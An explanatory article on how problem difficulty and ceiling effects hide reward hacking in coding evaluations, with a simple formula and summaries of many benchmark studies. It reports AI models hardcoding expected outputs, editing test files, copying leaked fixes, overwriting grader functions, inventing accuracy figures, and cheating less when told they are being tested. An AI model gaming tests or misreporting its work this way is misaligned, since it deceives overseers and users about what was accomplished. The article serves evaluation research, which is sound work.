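# Ceiling Effects That Hide Reward Hacking in Coding Evaluations

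## Reward hacking in coding evaluations and what a ceiling effect is

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing the task as intended. Language models sometimes do this when they write software, producing code that passes a problem's tests without solving the problem. To measure how often this happens, evaluators give a model many problems and check each run (one attempt by one model at one problem) for hacks. The hacking rate is the share of runs in which they detect a hack.

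A low hacking rate is evidence of a model's honesty only if the model had something to gain by cheating. Suppose a model solves 98 of the 100 problems in a benchmark (a fixed set of problems for comparing models) and the evaluator finds no hacks. The model may work honestly even when honest work is failing, or the problems may have been so easy that it rarely had a reason to cheat. In the 98 runs where it had a correct program, a hack would have added nothing to its score. Cheating could have raised the score only in the other two runs, which are little evidence of how the model tends to behave when it can't solve a problem.

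### How a coding evaluation works, and where exploits enter

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) presents a benchmark for reward hacking with a fairly typical layout. The model works as an agent, which can read and edit files and run commands over many steps. Its workspace is a directory with four files: the problem statement, an unfinished program for the model to complete, a file of test cases, and a script that runs the program on those cases. Each test case pairs an input with the correct output. The model has ten minutes and can run the script during that time.

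The model can read the tests in that file, so they are called visible tests. Gabor and colleagues also set aside a random 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the model. The evaluator checks the program with these held-out tests, which the model cannot see while it works. In most coding benchmarks, the score is the share of problems for which the final program passes every test.

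A model could exploit anything in this arrangement that it can read or change. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of a number's digits and has two visible tests, in which 123 should give 6 and 405 should give 9. A model hardcodes the expected outputs if its program prints 6 for 123 and 9 for 405 but has no method for any other number. Held-out tests catch this because the program fails on other numbers, such as 862. A model alters the tests if its program wrongly gives 7 for 123 and the model changes the expected answer in the test file to 7. This works only if the evaluator grades with the altered file.

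Leaked answers are harder to guard against. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found examples in the logs of its own evaluations. In one, OpenAI's o3 model was supposed to fix a bug in an open-source library, but it looked up a newer version of the library online and read the existing fix. Held-out tests do little to catch this, because a copied fix is correct and passes them.

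The boundaries of reward hacking depend partly on the definition chosen. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) limits the term to exploits aimed at a reward or a measurement, and distinguishes it from specification gaming, the broader phenomenon of satisfying the letter of an objective but missing its purpose. Hamin and Edelman (2025), reporting CAISI's findings, use the term "evaluation cheating" and divide it into grader gaming (for example, hardcoded outputs) and solution contamination (leaked answers). Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, defines reward hacking as obtaining the answer instead of deriving it. The test in CAISI's *Background* to the log search is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood about the rules.

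These choices can greatly change the measured rate of reward hacking. Gabor and colleagues keep a separate category for heuristic solutions, programs that use some real method to pass many of the tests but do not solve the general problem. For example, a program might solve small inputs correctly but return a fixed answer for all large ones. With OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge, 4.5 percent of the runs by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 count as reward hacking in the strict sense, or 25.3 percent if heuristic solutions are included.

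### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what it gets away with

Capability is what a model is able to do, and propensity is what it tends to do. Evaluators usually read a benchmark score as a measure of capability and a hacking rate as a measure of propensity. The trouble is that capability gets into the hacking rate from two sides. A model that can solve a problem has less use for a hack, and a model that cannot find or carry out the exploit will not record a successful one, whatever its propensity. (Less use is not the same as none. In one EvilGenie run Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro edited the test script, and the program it handed in turned out to be correct under the original script anyway.)

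An attempted hack also differs from a successful one, which earns the score. On SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark, Hamin and Edelman report successful cheating through solution contamination in at least 0.1 percent of logs and through grader gaming in at least 0.2 percent. Attempts were much more common across the benchmarks that CAISI searched. Some models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but this didn't improve their scores because the scoring system restores the originals before grading. On Cybench, a set of computer-security puzzles in which the answer is a secret string, all fourteen models tried at least once to guess the string without solving the puzzle, but no guess succeeded.

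The gap is easiest to see in *X-Coder* (2026), a study of training models on synthetic contest problems, which includes a manual inspection of 700 of one model's runs. Sixty of them, or 8.6 percent, contained a hacking pattern, mostly sample inputs and outputs hardcoded into the program. Fifty-nine of the 60 failed every hidden test. The other one also contained a correct general algorithm, so the hardcoded samples did not affect its result. The hacking rate is therefore 8.6 percent if all attempts are counted, but zero if only hacks that caused a pass are counted.

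In these figures, the hack rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. The model passed 566 of the 700 runs and failed 134. Of the failed runs, 59 (44 percent) contained a hack, compared with only one of the passing runs. Part of this concentration is automatic, since a program that contains only the sample answers is bound to fail the hidden tests. Still, a reader who saw only the passing runs might think the model almost never hacked.

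Studies disagree about whether to count hacks only among solutions that pass the visible tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking emerges in training, does so on the grounds that a model failing every visible test would otherwise get a hacking rate of zero without having shown any resistance to hacking. But Gabor and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes hardcoded a handful of the visible cases and failed the rest, and a count limited to passing solutions misses these hacks. Both points seem right. The choice depends on whether one wants to measure attempted or successful hacks, and attempts are usually better evidence of a model's propensity to hack. When Gui closed the leaks in a test environment so that no model could recover the answer, nearly every model still tried to, mostly on the hardest problems, though a count of successes would have been zero.

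### Ceiling and floor effects

A ceiling effect is the loss of information that occurs when a test is so easy that nearly all results are at the top of the scale. For example, if a teacher tests a class of fourteen-year-olds on single-digit sums, almost everyone will get full marks, and the teacher will learn very little about who is good at mathematics.

Now suppose the teacher had also left the answer sheet on the front desk to see who would look, and nobody did. Pupils who can add 3 and 4 don't need an answer sheet, so this doesn't show that the class is honest. A hacking evaluation made of easy problems has the same defect. The ceiling is in the solve rate, while the hacking rate is near zero, at the bottom of its own scale. The ceiling matters for hacking because it leaves no problems on which hacking would help.

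A floor effect loses the same information at the bottom of the scale. If the teacher sets the class a postgraduate exam and locks the answer sheet in a safe, everyone scores zero and nobody cheats, so the teacher learns nothing about the students' honesty. A floor effect for hacking occurs only when the model can neither solve the problem nor use the exploit. If the exam is impossible for the students but the answer sheet is lying on the desk, the exam is quite a good test of honesty.

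### Two families of benchmarks

Most of the evidence on reward hacking in code comes from problems of two kinds, contest puzzles and repairs to existing software.

LiveCodeBench is the main source of contest puzzles. For *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 on the competition websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and they designed the collection to grow. Each problem asks for a short self-contained program and comes with a contest date, a difficulty label (easy, medium or hard) and about 17 tests on average. Models at the time scored close to zero on most contest problems, so the scores could hardly separate one model from another. Jain and colleagues left out the hardest problems to avoid this floor effect. By January 2026, the model in *X-Coder* was passing 81 percent of its runs on a later release.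 EvilGenie also draws its 154 problems from later releases, all labeled "hard".

*SWE-bench* (2023) gathered 2,294 issues from 12 popular Python repositories, each with the change that had resolved it. A repository stores a software project's code and its history, and an issue is a report of something to fix or add. The model gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must edit the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model must pass all the tests without seeing them. Some tests fail until someone fixes the problem, and others check that nothing else has broken. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96 percent of the issues.

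In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers remove faulty problems and published a subset of 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score on it was 80.9 percent, and the true ceiling may not have been much higher. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole set. So the failures that remain near the top of a benchmark come disproportionately from problems whose tests reject correct work, and they are also the runs in which a hack could raise the score most.

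Scores on a successor, SWE-bench Pro, approached the ceiling even faster. Frontier models rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent on its 731 public tasks in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken.

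### Memorization and training cutoffs

A problem can also be easy because it appeared in the model's training data. Memorization is a model's retention of a problem, its tests or its solution from that data, and public benchmarks are prone to it because developers train models on large amounts of public text and code. OpenAI compares this to sharing the questions and answers with students before an exam, which helps them do better even if they don't learn the answers by heart. In its audit, every model it probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 produced one complete fix from a fragment of the issue's text. A remembered solution passes the tests without an exploit, so the run looks like an honest success, although the model had no need to cheat.

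Evaluators try to control for this with the training cutoff, the date after which no material entered a model's training data. A model cannot have memorized a problem that first appeared after its cutoff, though it may well have seen similar ones. When a developer does not publish the cutoff, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date, which is more cautious. LiveCodeBench includes contest dates so that evaluators can compare older problems with newer ones. Using recent problems does not prevent leaks through the workspace or the internet during the run, which CAISI treats as a separate problem.

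### What people now use hacking rates for

This matters outside technical papers because companies and the press now use hacking rates to rank models and to claim progress from one generation to the next. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists the share of runs in which an agent cheated across 25 scenarios built on ordinary tasks, not only coding. In November 2026 it listed 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Differences that large are probably meaningful, but the rates alone do not show how much of the difference is propensity, because that depends on whether the tasks were about equally hard for each model.

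Claims about model generations have the same form. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That measure covers more than reward hacking, but readers interpret it in much the same way. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) repeats, for a general readership, a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat.

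A model that behaves better when told it is being tested can have a low cheating rate on problems of any difficulty, not just easy ones. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 through environments designed to tempt models into cheating and found rates near zero in almost all of them. The average was about 10 percent, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, and the cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent.

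When the set of problems stays the same, though, difficulty is the first thing to check, because each new generation of models solves them more easily. Anthropic's tests flagged reward hacking in 14 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's runs and 1 percent of its successor Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On EvilGenie, the hacking rate also fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but Gabor and colleagues could not rule out that the hacking had only moved to harder tasks.

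## How problem difficulty limits the hacking rate that can be observed

A model that hacks less often than its predecessor on the same problems may be less inclined to hack, or it may get stuck less often. A short formula shows how much getting stuck less often can lower the hacking rate.

### The two parts of the observed rate

The honest solve rate, s, is the share of runs that the model would pass without any exploit. The conditional hacking rate, p, is the probability that the model hacks in a run where its honest attempt would fail. A third quantity, g, is the probability that it hacks in a run where its honest attempt would have passed. Every run belongs to one group or the other, so over all runs

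observed hacking rate = (1 − s)p + sg

Suppose first that g is zero, so the model hacks only when it would otherwise fail. Let p be 0.10, and give the model 1,000 runs. If s is 0.60, honest work fails in 400 runs and the model hacks in 40 of them, so the observed rate is 4 percent. If s is 0.95, honest work fails in 50 runs and the model hacks in 5 of them, so the observed rate is 0.5 percent. The model is equally likely to hack when honest work fails in both cases, but the observed rate is one eighth as high on the easier problems.

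The same arithmetic can put two models in the wrong order:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solve rate (s) | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Conditional hacking rate (p) | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Runs in 1,000 where honest work fails | 400 | 50 |
| Hacks in 1,000 runs | 20 | 15 |
| Observed hacking rate | 2.0% | 1.5% |

Model B is six times as likely as Model A to hack when it is stuck, but it looks safer because A gets stuck eight times as often. B's observed hacking rate would exceed A's only if B were more than eight times as likely to hack when stuck. Even if B hacked every time honest work failed, its observed rate could not exceed 5 percent.

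The formula holds by definition, but p is an average over the runs that a model would fail, so it depends on the problems as well as the model. As a model improves, the problems it still fails are mostly the hardest ones, and it may hack on those at a different rate than it did on the problems it has since learned to solve. An evaluator also cannot always observe s, because a model that hacks at the first step leaves no honest attempt to grade.

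### Does hacking follow honest failure?

Setting g to zero assumes that models hack as a last resort. *X-Coder* inspected four attempts at each of 175 LiveCodeBench problems and found a hacking pattern in 60 runs. The results fit this assumption, since 59 of those runs failed the hidden tests. The model had hardcoded the sample cases in 56 of the 60 runs and printed a constant or a similarly empty guess in the other four.

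The share of failures that were hacks is less certain. The model passed 81 percent of the inspected runs, but *X-Coder* reports a best score of only 63.4 percent for its models on the same problems, and the paper does not explain the difference. At that lower pass rate, about 256 of the 700 runs would have failed, and hacks would make up 23 percent of the failures instead of 44 percent. At either rate, hacks are far more common among the failures than among the passes. But code that hardcodes the sample answers fails the hidden tests anyway, so the count alone does not establish that the model hacked after failing to solve the problem.

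The timing of hacks is better evidence, since models that hack because honest work is going badly should do so after a series of failures. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern inside three models. Each model wrote stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering a corrupted backup. Some tasks went well and some went badly, but none of the stories involved cheating. The researchers used the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of story to derive a measure called task badness. It rises as a model reads that its fix has repeatedly failed the tests, and levels off after about ten failures.

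They then tracked task badness while the models tried to fix bugs under contradictory tests, which made an honest pass impossible. In Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, task badness rose over the ten turns before a hack but barely changed over the matching turns in runs without one. After the hack, it fell almost to the level of runs on solvable problems. Artificially lowering the measure by a moderate amount cut cheating on one task from 97 to 39 percent. The model still recognized that the tests were impossible, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. Artificially raising the measure on another task increased cheating from 41 to 87 percent. These artificial changes were about ten times as large as the natural rise before a hack, so the natural rise probably explains only part of the cheating.

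Runs that get stuck do not always cheat. Of the Qwen runs that never cheated, 73 percent at some point reached the level of task badness at which other runs cheated. This is compatible with the formula, in which p can take any value from zero to one.

The other two models fit the pattern less well. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was high in failing runs whether or not the model went on to hack. Google's Gemma-4-31B did show a rise in task badness before hacks on the impossible bug fixes. But Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also gave it a business assignment in which it could open a competitor's finished work, and in most of the runs where it cheated, it opened the file after at most one rejection. The instructions did not make clear whether this was allowed, so Gemma may not have treated it as cheating.

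### Hacking when the honest route is open

The value of g is not zero when, for example, the shortcut takes less effort than honest work or training has made hacking habitual.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Its judges classified the final solution as reward hacking in 57.1 percent of their decisions. Hacking fell as the datasets grew, which the paper attributes to larger datasets making honest work easier. The formula predicts this drop when p is larger than g. But the agents took the shortcut more often where it was still the easiest way to get a high score, which suggests that their choice depends on effort as well as on whether honest work fails.

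A more direct way to look for g is to forbid the shortcut and see whether the model can still solve the problem. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty puzzles from Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges. The agents could search the web, where solutions to many of the puzzles are available. Each model attempted every puzzle once with no rule about cheating, once with an instruction to solve it legitimately, and once with a severe warning that cheating meant automatic failure. The researchers used a language-model judge and a pattern search to check every transcript for cheating, and human reviewers resolved the disagreements.

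With no rule, the models produced 132 clean passes and 78 passes that involved cheating. Under the severe warning, they produced 174 clean passes and 11 that involved cheating. If they had cheated only on puzzles they could not otherwise solve, the number of clean passes should have stayed at about 132. Instead, it rose by 42 while the number of cheated passes fell by 67, so in net terms honest work replaced about three in five of the lost cheated passes.

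Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is the most striking case. With no rule against cheating, it tried to cheat on 15 of the 23 puzzles and finished with 8 clean passes and 11 cheated ones. When told to solve the puzzles legitimately, it passed 20, all cleanly. Since it failed only 3 puzzles in this later run, at least 12 of its 15 attempts to cheat were on puzzles that it then solved honestly. If the later run is a fair guide to what the model could do, g is at least 0.60 (12 of 20). Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can move a model's result by about four puzzles between runs, much less than the rise of twelve in clean passes.

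Cheating in these runs often began without a long struggle first. In sessions with no rule, the median case began 42 percent of the way through, and some began in the opening steps. A model with web search and no instruction against using it may simply look up the answer.

A model can also reach a high g through habit, as happened in a training experiment on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen 3 4B, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. They left a gap in the grader that let a submitted program replace the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of its responses. It discovered the gap after about 80 to 100 training steps. By the end, 79 percent of its responses passed only because they had replaced the test function. Another 14 percent replaced it even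 though they also contained a correct solution.

In the remaining 7 percent of responses, the model did not try to hack the grader. Even if all of those responses were correct, the model tried to overwrite the grader in at least two thirds of the responses where it had solved the problem. In some training runs, correct solutions later became rarer because the model stopped writing a working program alongside the hack. Hacking can therefore also lower s, which the formula treats as given.

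A ceiling effect would hardly hide hacking by a model like this. As s approaches 1, the observed rate approaches g, so the rate on very easy problems mostly reflects how often the model hacks without needing to. Even a small g can account for most of the hacks on such problems. With s at 0.95, p at 0.10 and g at 0.02, the observed rate is 2.4 percent, and about four fifths of the hacks come from runs that the model could have passed honestly. An evaluator who assumed that the model hacks only when it can't pass honestly would estimate p at 0.48, nearly five times its true value.

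Comparisons between models do not show which pattern is more common. Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship between a model's solve rate and how often it tried to cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), likewise reports no clear trend with capability in its cybersecurity tests, in which every model attempted to cheat at least sometimes. If all models had the same p and hacked only when they needed to, the stronger ones should have cheated less. But p surely differs between developers, and AISI attributes much of the variation to how each model was trained. The lack of a trend is therefore only weak evidence against the last-resort account.

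### Attempts or successes, and out of which runs

The formula also doesn't define a hack. In the LeetCode experiment, the rate is 93 percent if every attempt to replace the test function counts, and 79 percent if only attempts that were needed to pass count. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses the narrower rule: a response is a hack if it earns the reward while the loophole exists and fails once the loophole is removed. This is a sensible way to measure how much of a score is false, but it sets g to zero by definition, because it doesn't count correct programs that also attack the grader.

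Similar choices can make a hard task look safe. In *BAITBENCH*, one task has no real pattern to learn, so honest work cannot get a good score. The hacking rate there was 16.3 percent, lower than one would expect, against 82.5 percent on the task where it was highest. Agents on this task often read the test answers and used them to choose between candidate models. The judges had instructions not to count this alone as hacking if the submitted solution did not incorporate the leak and scored no better than chance on fresh data.

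The choice of attempts in the denominator can matter just as much. *Maco-RL* (2026), a study of training agents on a mixture of tasks, describes models that recovered the target code from copies left in their environment. In one early training run, they did this in 12.33 percent of all attempts in a coding environment and in 42.84 percent of the attempts that earned a reward. The hacks are the same in both figures, but the second excludes attempts that earned nothing.

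The gap between the two rates depends on difficulty. If p is again 0.10, g is zero, and every hack succeeds, hacks make up 9 percent of all runs but 47 percent of passing runs on problems where s is 0.10. Where s is 0.95, they make up about 0.5 percent of both. The rate among passing runs can therefore make a model look very dishonest on hard problems, while the ceiling still hides its behavior on easy ones.

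Counting only failed runs comes closer to p, but it works only where hacks don't succeed. Nearly all the hardcoded samples in *X-Coder* failed the hidden tests, so a reader could find them among the failures. A successful hack makes its run count as a pass, so if every hack succeeded, the failed runs would contain no hacks.

The two audits of Cybench report very different cheating rates. In the newer one, Kouremetis and colleagues found cheating in 37.1 percent of passes when they gave no rule against it, whereas Hamin and Edelman report successful cheating in at least 0.3 percent of CAISI's logs. The first figure is a share of passes, and the second is a share of all runs. The newer audit's 78 cheated passes are 15.4 percent of its 506 runs. Using all runs for both figures removes more than half of the difference in percentage points, but the newer figure is still about fifty times the older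 one.

Several other conditions differed:

- The newer audit labels a pass as cheated if the transcript contains any cheating attempt, such as a web search that names the competition, whether or not the search led to the answer. CAISI counted solutions that were due to cheating, after human review, and gives its figure as a lower bound.
- CAISI searched historical logs, many of them from older models. CAISI found only four successful cases on Cybench, three by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by o3.
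- The agents in the newer audit had dedicated tools for searching the web and fetching pages, while those in CAISI's logs went online through general command-line and programming tools.
- CAISI used 40 Cybench tasks, and the newer audit used only the 23 of medium difficulty.

*Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that CAISI's Cybench prompts had not told models to avoid looking up solutions. A stricter prompt therefore doesn't explain the gap between the two figures, although Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that rules against cheating may have held down the rates in other evaluations. Nobody has measured how much each of the remaining differences contributes, so the two figures don't show that cheating became fifty times as common.

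### When a high pass rate is not an honest ceiling

Successful hacks count as passes, so a model can have a pass rate near 100 percent even if it often had reason to hack. Suppose a model can honestly solve 600 of 1,000 problems and hacks its way through 350 of the remaining 400. If the evaluator misses the hacks, the results show a 95 percent pass rate and no cheating, just as they would for an honest model that solved 95 percent of an easier set of problems.

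Cybench has a similar problem. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the benchmark saturated, with pass rates near 100 percent. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, Anthropic computed those rates without checking the transcripts for cheating. In their own runs with no rule, Opus 4.6 passed 20 of the 23 puzzles but cheated in 5 of those passes. Under the severe warning it still had 17 clean passes, so most of its apparent ability was real. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had 10 passes with no rule, only 2 of them clean. It solved 9 cleanly when told to work legitimately, so the 2 clean passes understated its ability. A cheated pass is therefore poor evidence of whether the model could have solved the problem legitimately.

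The way cheating attempts are scored can greatly change estimates of a model's capability. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

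Weak tests can also raise a pass rate. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark on which OpenAI had found tests that reject correct work. Rajan looked for tests that accept incorrect work. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote deliberately wrong fixes for each task, and Rajan ran the existing tests on them. A task counted as hackable if at least one wrong fix passed. Fourteen tasks, or 28.5 percent, were hackable: nine in the first round of wrong fixes, and five more after the model saw why its earlier attempts had failed.

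Rajan then compared results on the hackable and the sound tasks across 134 public submissions to the benchmark. Pass rates were 25.64 points higher on the hackable tasks. Some of that gap arises because those tasks were also easier, so Rajan compared tasks that human developers had rated in the same band of difficulty. The gap shrank to 14.14 points, and it favored the hackable tasks for 123 of the 134 submissions.

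The result is suggestive, but weaker than the number of submissions implies. All 134 comparisons use the same 49 tasks, from only two of the benchmark's twelve code repositories, so a few unusual tasks could shift every submission's result in the same direction. Human difficulty ratings are also coarse, and the hackable tasks may be easier for models in ways that the ratings miss. The gap could also exist without any hacking, because an honest but slightly wrong bug fix is more likely to pass a weak test than a strong one.

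Evaluators who read the transcripts still have to separate reward hacking from other unearned passes. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven tests it had been asked for but put them in a new file instead of the existing one that the grading rules required. The tests ran successfully, and the audit classed the pass as unearned but not as reward hacking. Another agent was supposed to write a test file but copied it from a public website, and the audit counted that as reward hacking.

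## Experiments that vary difficulty and count the hacks

If models hack mainly when honest work fails, they should hack more often on harder problems. The ideal test would give a model several versions of one task that need different amounts of honest work but offer the same exploit. No study fully meets this standard. Some change the exploit along with the difficulty, and others compare tasks that have little in common.

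### Harder variants of the same tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* comes closest to this ideal for practical computer work. It tests 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on four kinds of tasks: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through log files, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from scattered pieces. The model has 15 minutes to work in an isolated environment without network access. Its instructions do not mention cheating or monitoring.

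One task asks for a list of identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. An honest solution takes about eight tool calls, each a single command or file operation. In one run, o3 used two tool calls to find a file of grading data that contained the identifiers and copy them.

Every step of every task has a standard and a hard variant. The hard variant has two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, more decoys, stricter rules for the output format and more hidden checks. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard variants and 23 on the hard ones. According to the paper, the available exploits are the same in both. These are the hacking rates for seven of the 13 models, over all runs:

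| Model | Standard | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models hacked more often on the hard variants. If difficulty made no difference and each model's rate were equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 would rise about once in 8,000 tries. The smallest rises are not significant on their own. The paper's confidence interval for a rate of zero implies roughly 280 observations per model. If the hard variants had about as many, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of 1.8 percent is about five hacks.

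The standard variants made two models look as if they never hacked. The models rank in nearly the same order on the standard and hard variants, but the ratios between their hack rates differ. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model and differ in their later training. R1-Zero hacked 23 times as often as V3 on the standard variants and about 6 times as often on the hard ones.

A ceiling effect may explain only part of this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 86.2 percent of its runs on the benchmark, so it failed about one run in seven and still never hacked. It may hack so rarely when stuck that these failures were too few to reveal it, or it may hack more readily when stuck on harder tasks. Success rates on the hard variants would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper gives only hacking rates for those variants.

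The hard variants may also change what counts as a hack, because the benchmark applies automatic rules to each run's log and several of the changes could trigger those rules more often. The paper groups decoys with cached answers and other grading material that an agent should not use, so adding decoys may give an agent more places to break a rule. A partial solution that passes the visible checks but fails the hidden ones can count as special-casing, and more hidden checks will expose more partial solutions. The rules also cover runs that disrupt grading by exhausting memory or timing out, and an honest but slow program is more likely to do this under tighter limits.

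Three of 50 flagged runs checked by hand were false alarms, in which the agent had only listed a directory. False alarms would have to be far more common on the hard variants to explain a rise as large as o3's. But they could matter for the Claude models, whose rates on the hard variants are based on a handful of hacks.

Tighter time limits are harder to classify because they both increase difficulty, meaning that honest work is more likely to fail, and put the model under pressure. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented the accuracy figures for a model it had not trained and cited the limited time in its reasoning.

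The same benchmark links steps into chains of up to seven, where each step depends on the previous step's output. Hacking was rare in chains of one or two steps and rose moderately up to four. It jumped to an average of 8.1 percent across models at five steps, then leveled off or fell slightly.

This is weaker evidence about difficulty. A longer chain gives the model more chances to hack. At a constant rate of 2 percent per step, 9.6 percent of five-step chains would contain at least one hack. The fifth step is also the first whose result the model cannot check, because the grader tests it on hidden data. The paper attributes the jump to that change.

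### Puzzles with an adjustable difficulty

A simpler way to vary difficulty is to change one number. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this with text versions of three puzzles:

| Puzzle | What changed | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | Guesses allowed | 6 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks to move | 3 | 7 |
| 15-puzzle | Random moves that scramble the board | 5 | 50 |

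In Wordle, the player must find a hidden five-letter word; in Tower of Hanoi, move a stack of disks without placing a larger disk on a smaller one; and in the 15-puzzle, slide numbered tiles into order. For each game, the model also had a simulated file system with two planted exploits, a file containing the solution and a bug in the game's source code. A program recorded a hack whenever the model read the solution file or used the bug, so the count did not depend on a judge's opinion.

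Five models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5-Codex) played each puzzle ten times at each of five difficulty levels, for 750 runs in all. For most combinations of model and puzzle, the hacking rate rose steadily with difficulty. Chance may explain some of the exceptions, because a model with a true hacking rate of 50 percent could easily hack in two to eight of its ten runs at a given level. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than the results for any one model on one puzzle.

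In a Wordle run with only two guesses, one model read the game's source code before making a guess. It found the bug, planned to use it, and then also looked for a file containing the answer.

The three settings make the puzzles hard in different ways. Winning Wordle honestly in two guesses is mostly luck, so a rise in hacking there fits the idea that models hack because honest work would fail. In Tower of Hanoi, an honest win is always possible, but the minimum number of moves grows from 7 with three disks to 127 with seven. The planted bug greatly shortens the game by allowing larger disks on top of smaller ones. A model might hack at the hardest level to save effort, even if it could have finished honestly.

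Run length is another possible explanation, because a model that plays a longer game has more opportunities to look around the file system. Longer runs could contribute to the rise in Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle but not in Wordle, where the harder levels have fewer turns.

These experiments used games with loose rules. The prompt allowed the models to use the file system and did not forbid them from reading other files. Roth and colleagues concede that an agent may open a file out of curiosity. They argue that many of the hacks were deliberate, citing the fact that some models acknowledged the rules before breaking them and that a model that hacked once almost always did so again in later games.

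### Hard problems and unfair tests

In contest programming, the closest thing to a controlled comparison came from defective tests. All 154 problems in EvilGenie are hard, but Gabor and colleagues found that nine have tests that reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement. They call these problems ambiguous. For some, the expected answer follows an unstated rule, such as choosing the first valid answer in alphabetical order. For others, it is arbitrary, and a correct program can hardly pass without hardcoding the expected outputs.

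Three commercial coding agents attempted every problem. The table shows how many of their programs contained hardcoded test cases:

| Agent | 145 ordinary problems | 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 1 (0.7%) | 4 (44.4%) |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 (2.1%) | 3 (33.3%) |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 (0.0%) | 2 (22.2%) |

Together the agents hardcoded answers in 4 of 435 runs on the ordinary problems (0.9 percent) and in 9 of 27 runs on the ambiguous ones (33 percent). The higher rate comes from only nine problems, two of which the researchers identified while reviewing runs by hand. If they noticed those two because of the hacks, including them inflates the rate. But even if all six runs on those two problems were hacks, the rate on the other seven would still be 3 in 21, or 14 percent.

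On an ambiguous problem, a model may have a correct method, see the tests reject its valid answer, and hardcode the one they accept. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more willing to do this than to hardcode a wrong answer. That could explain why, on the contest problems of ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the task, GPT-5 hacked in about 0 percent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in about 5 percent.

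Failure alone often isn't enough to cause hacking. On the ordinary problems, the three agents submitted about 136 honest but incorrect programs, compared with four that contained hardcoded cases and about 30 heuristic solutions, nearly all from Claude Sonnet 4. The ten-minute limit may also have reduced hacking by ending some runs before the model detected that it was stuck.

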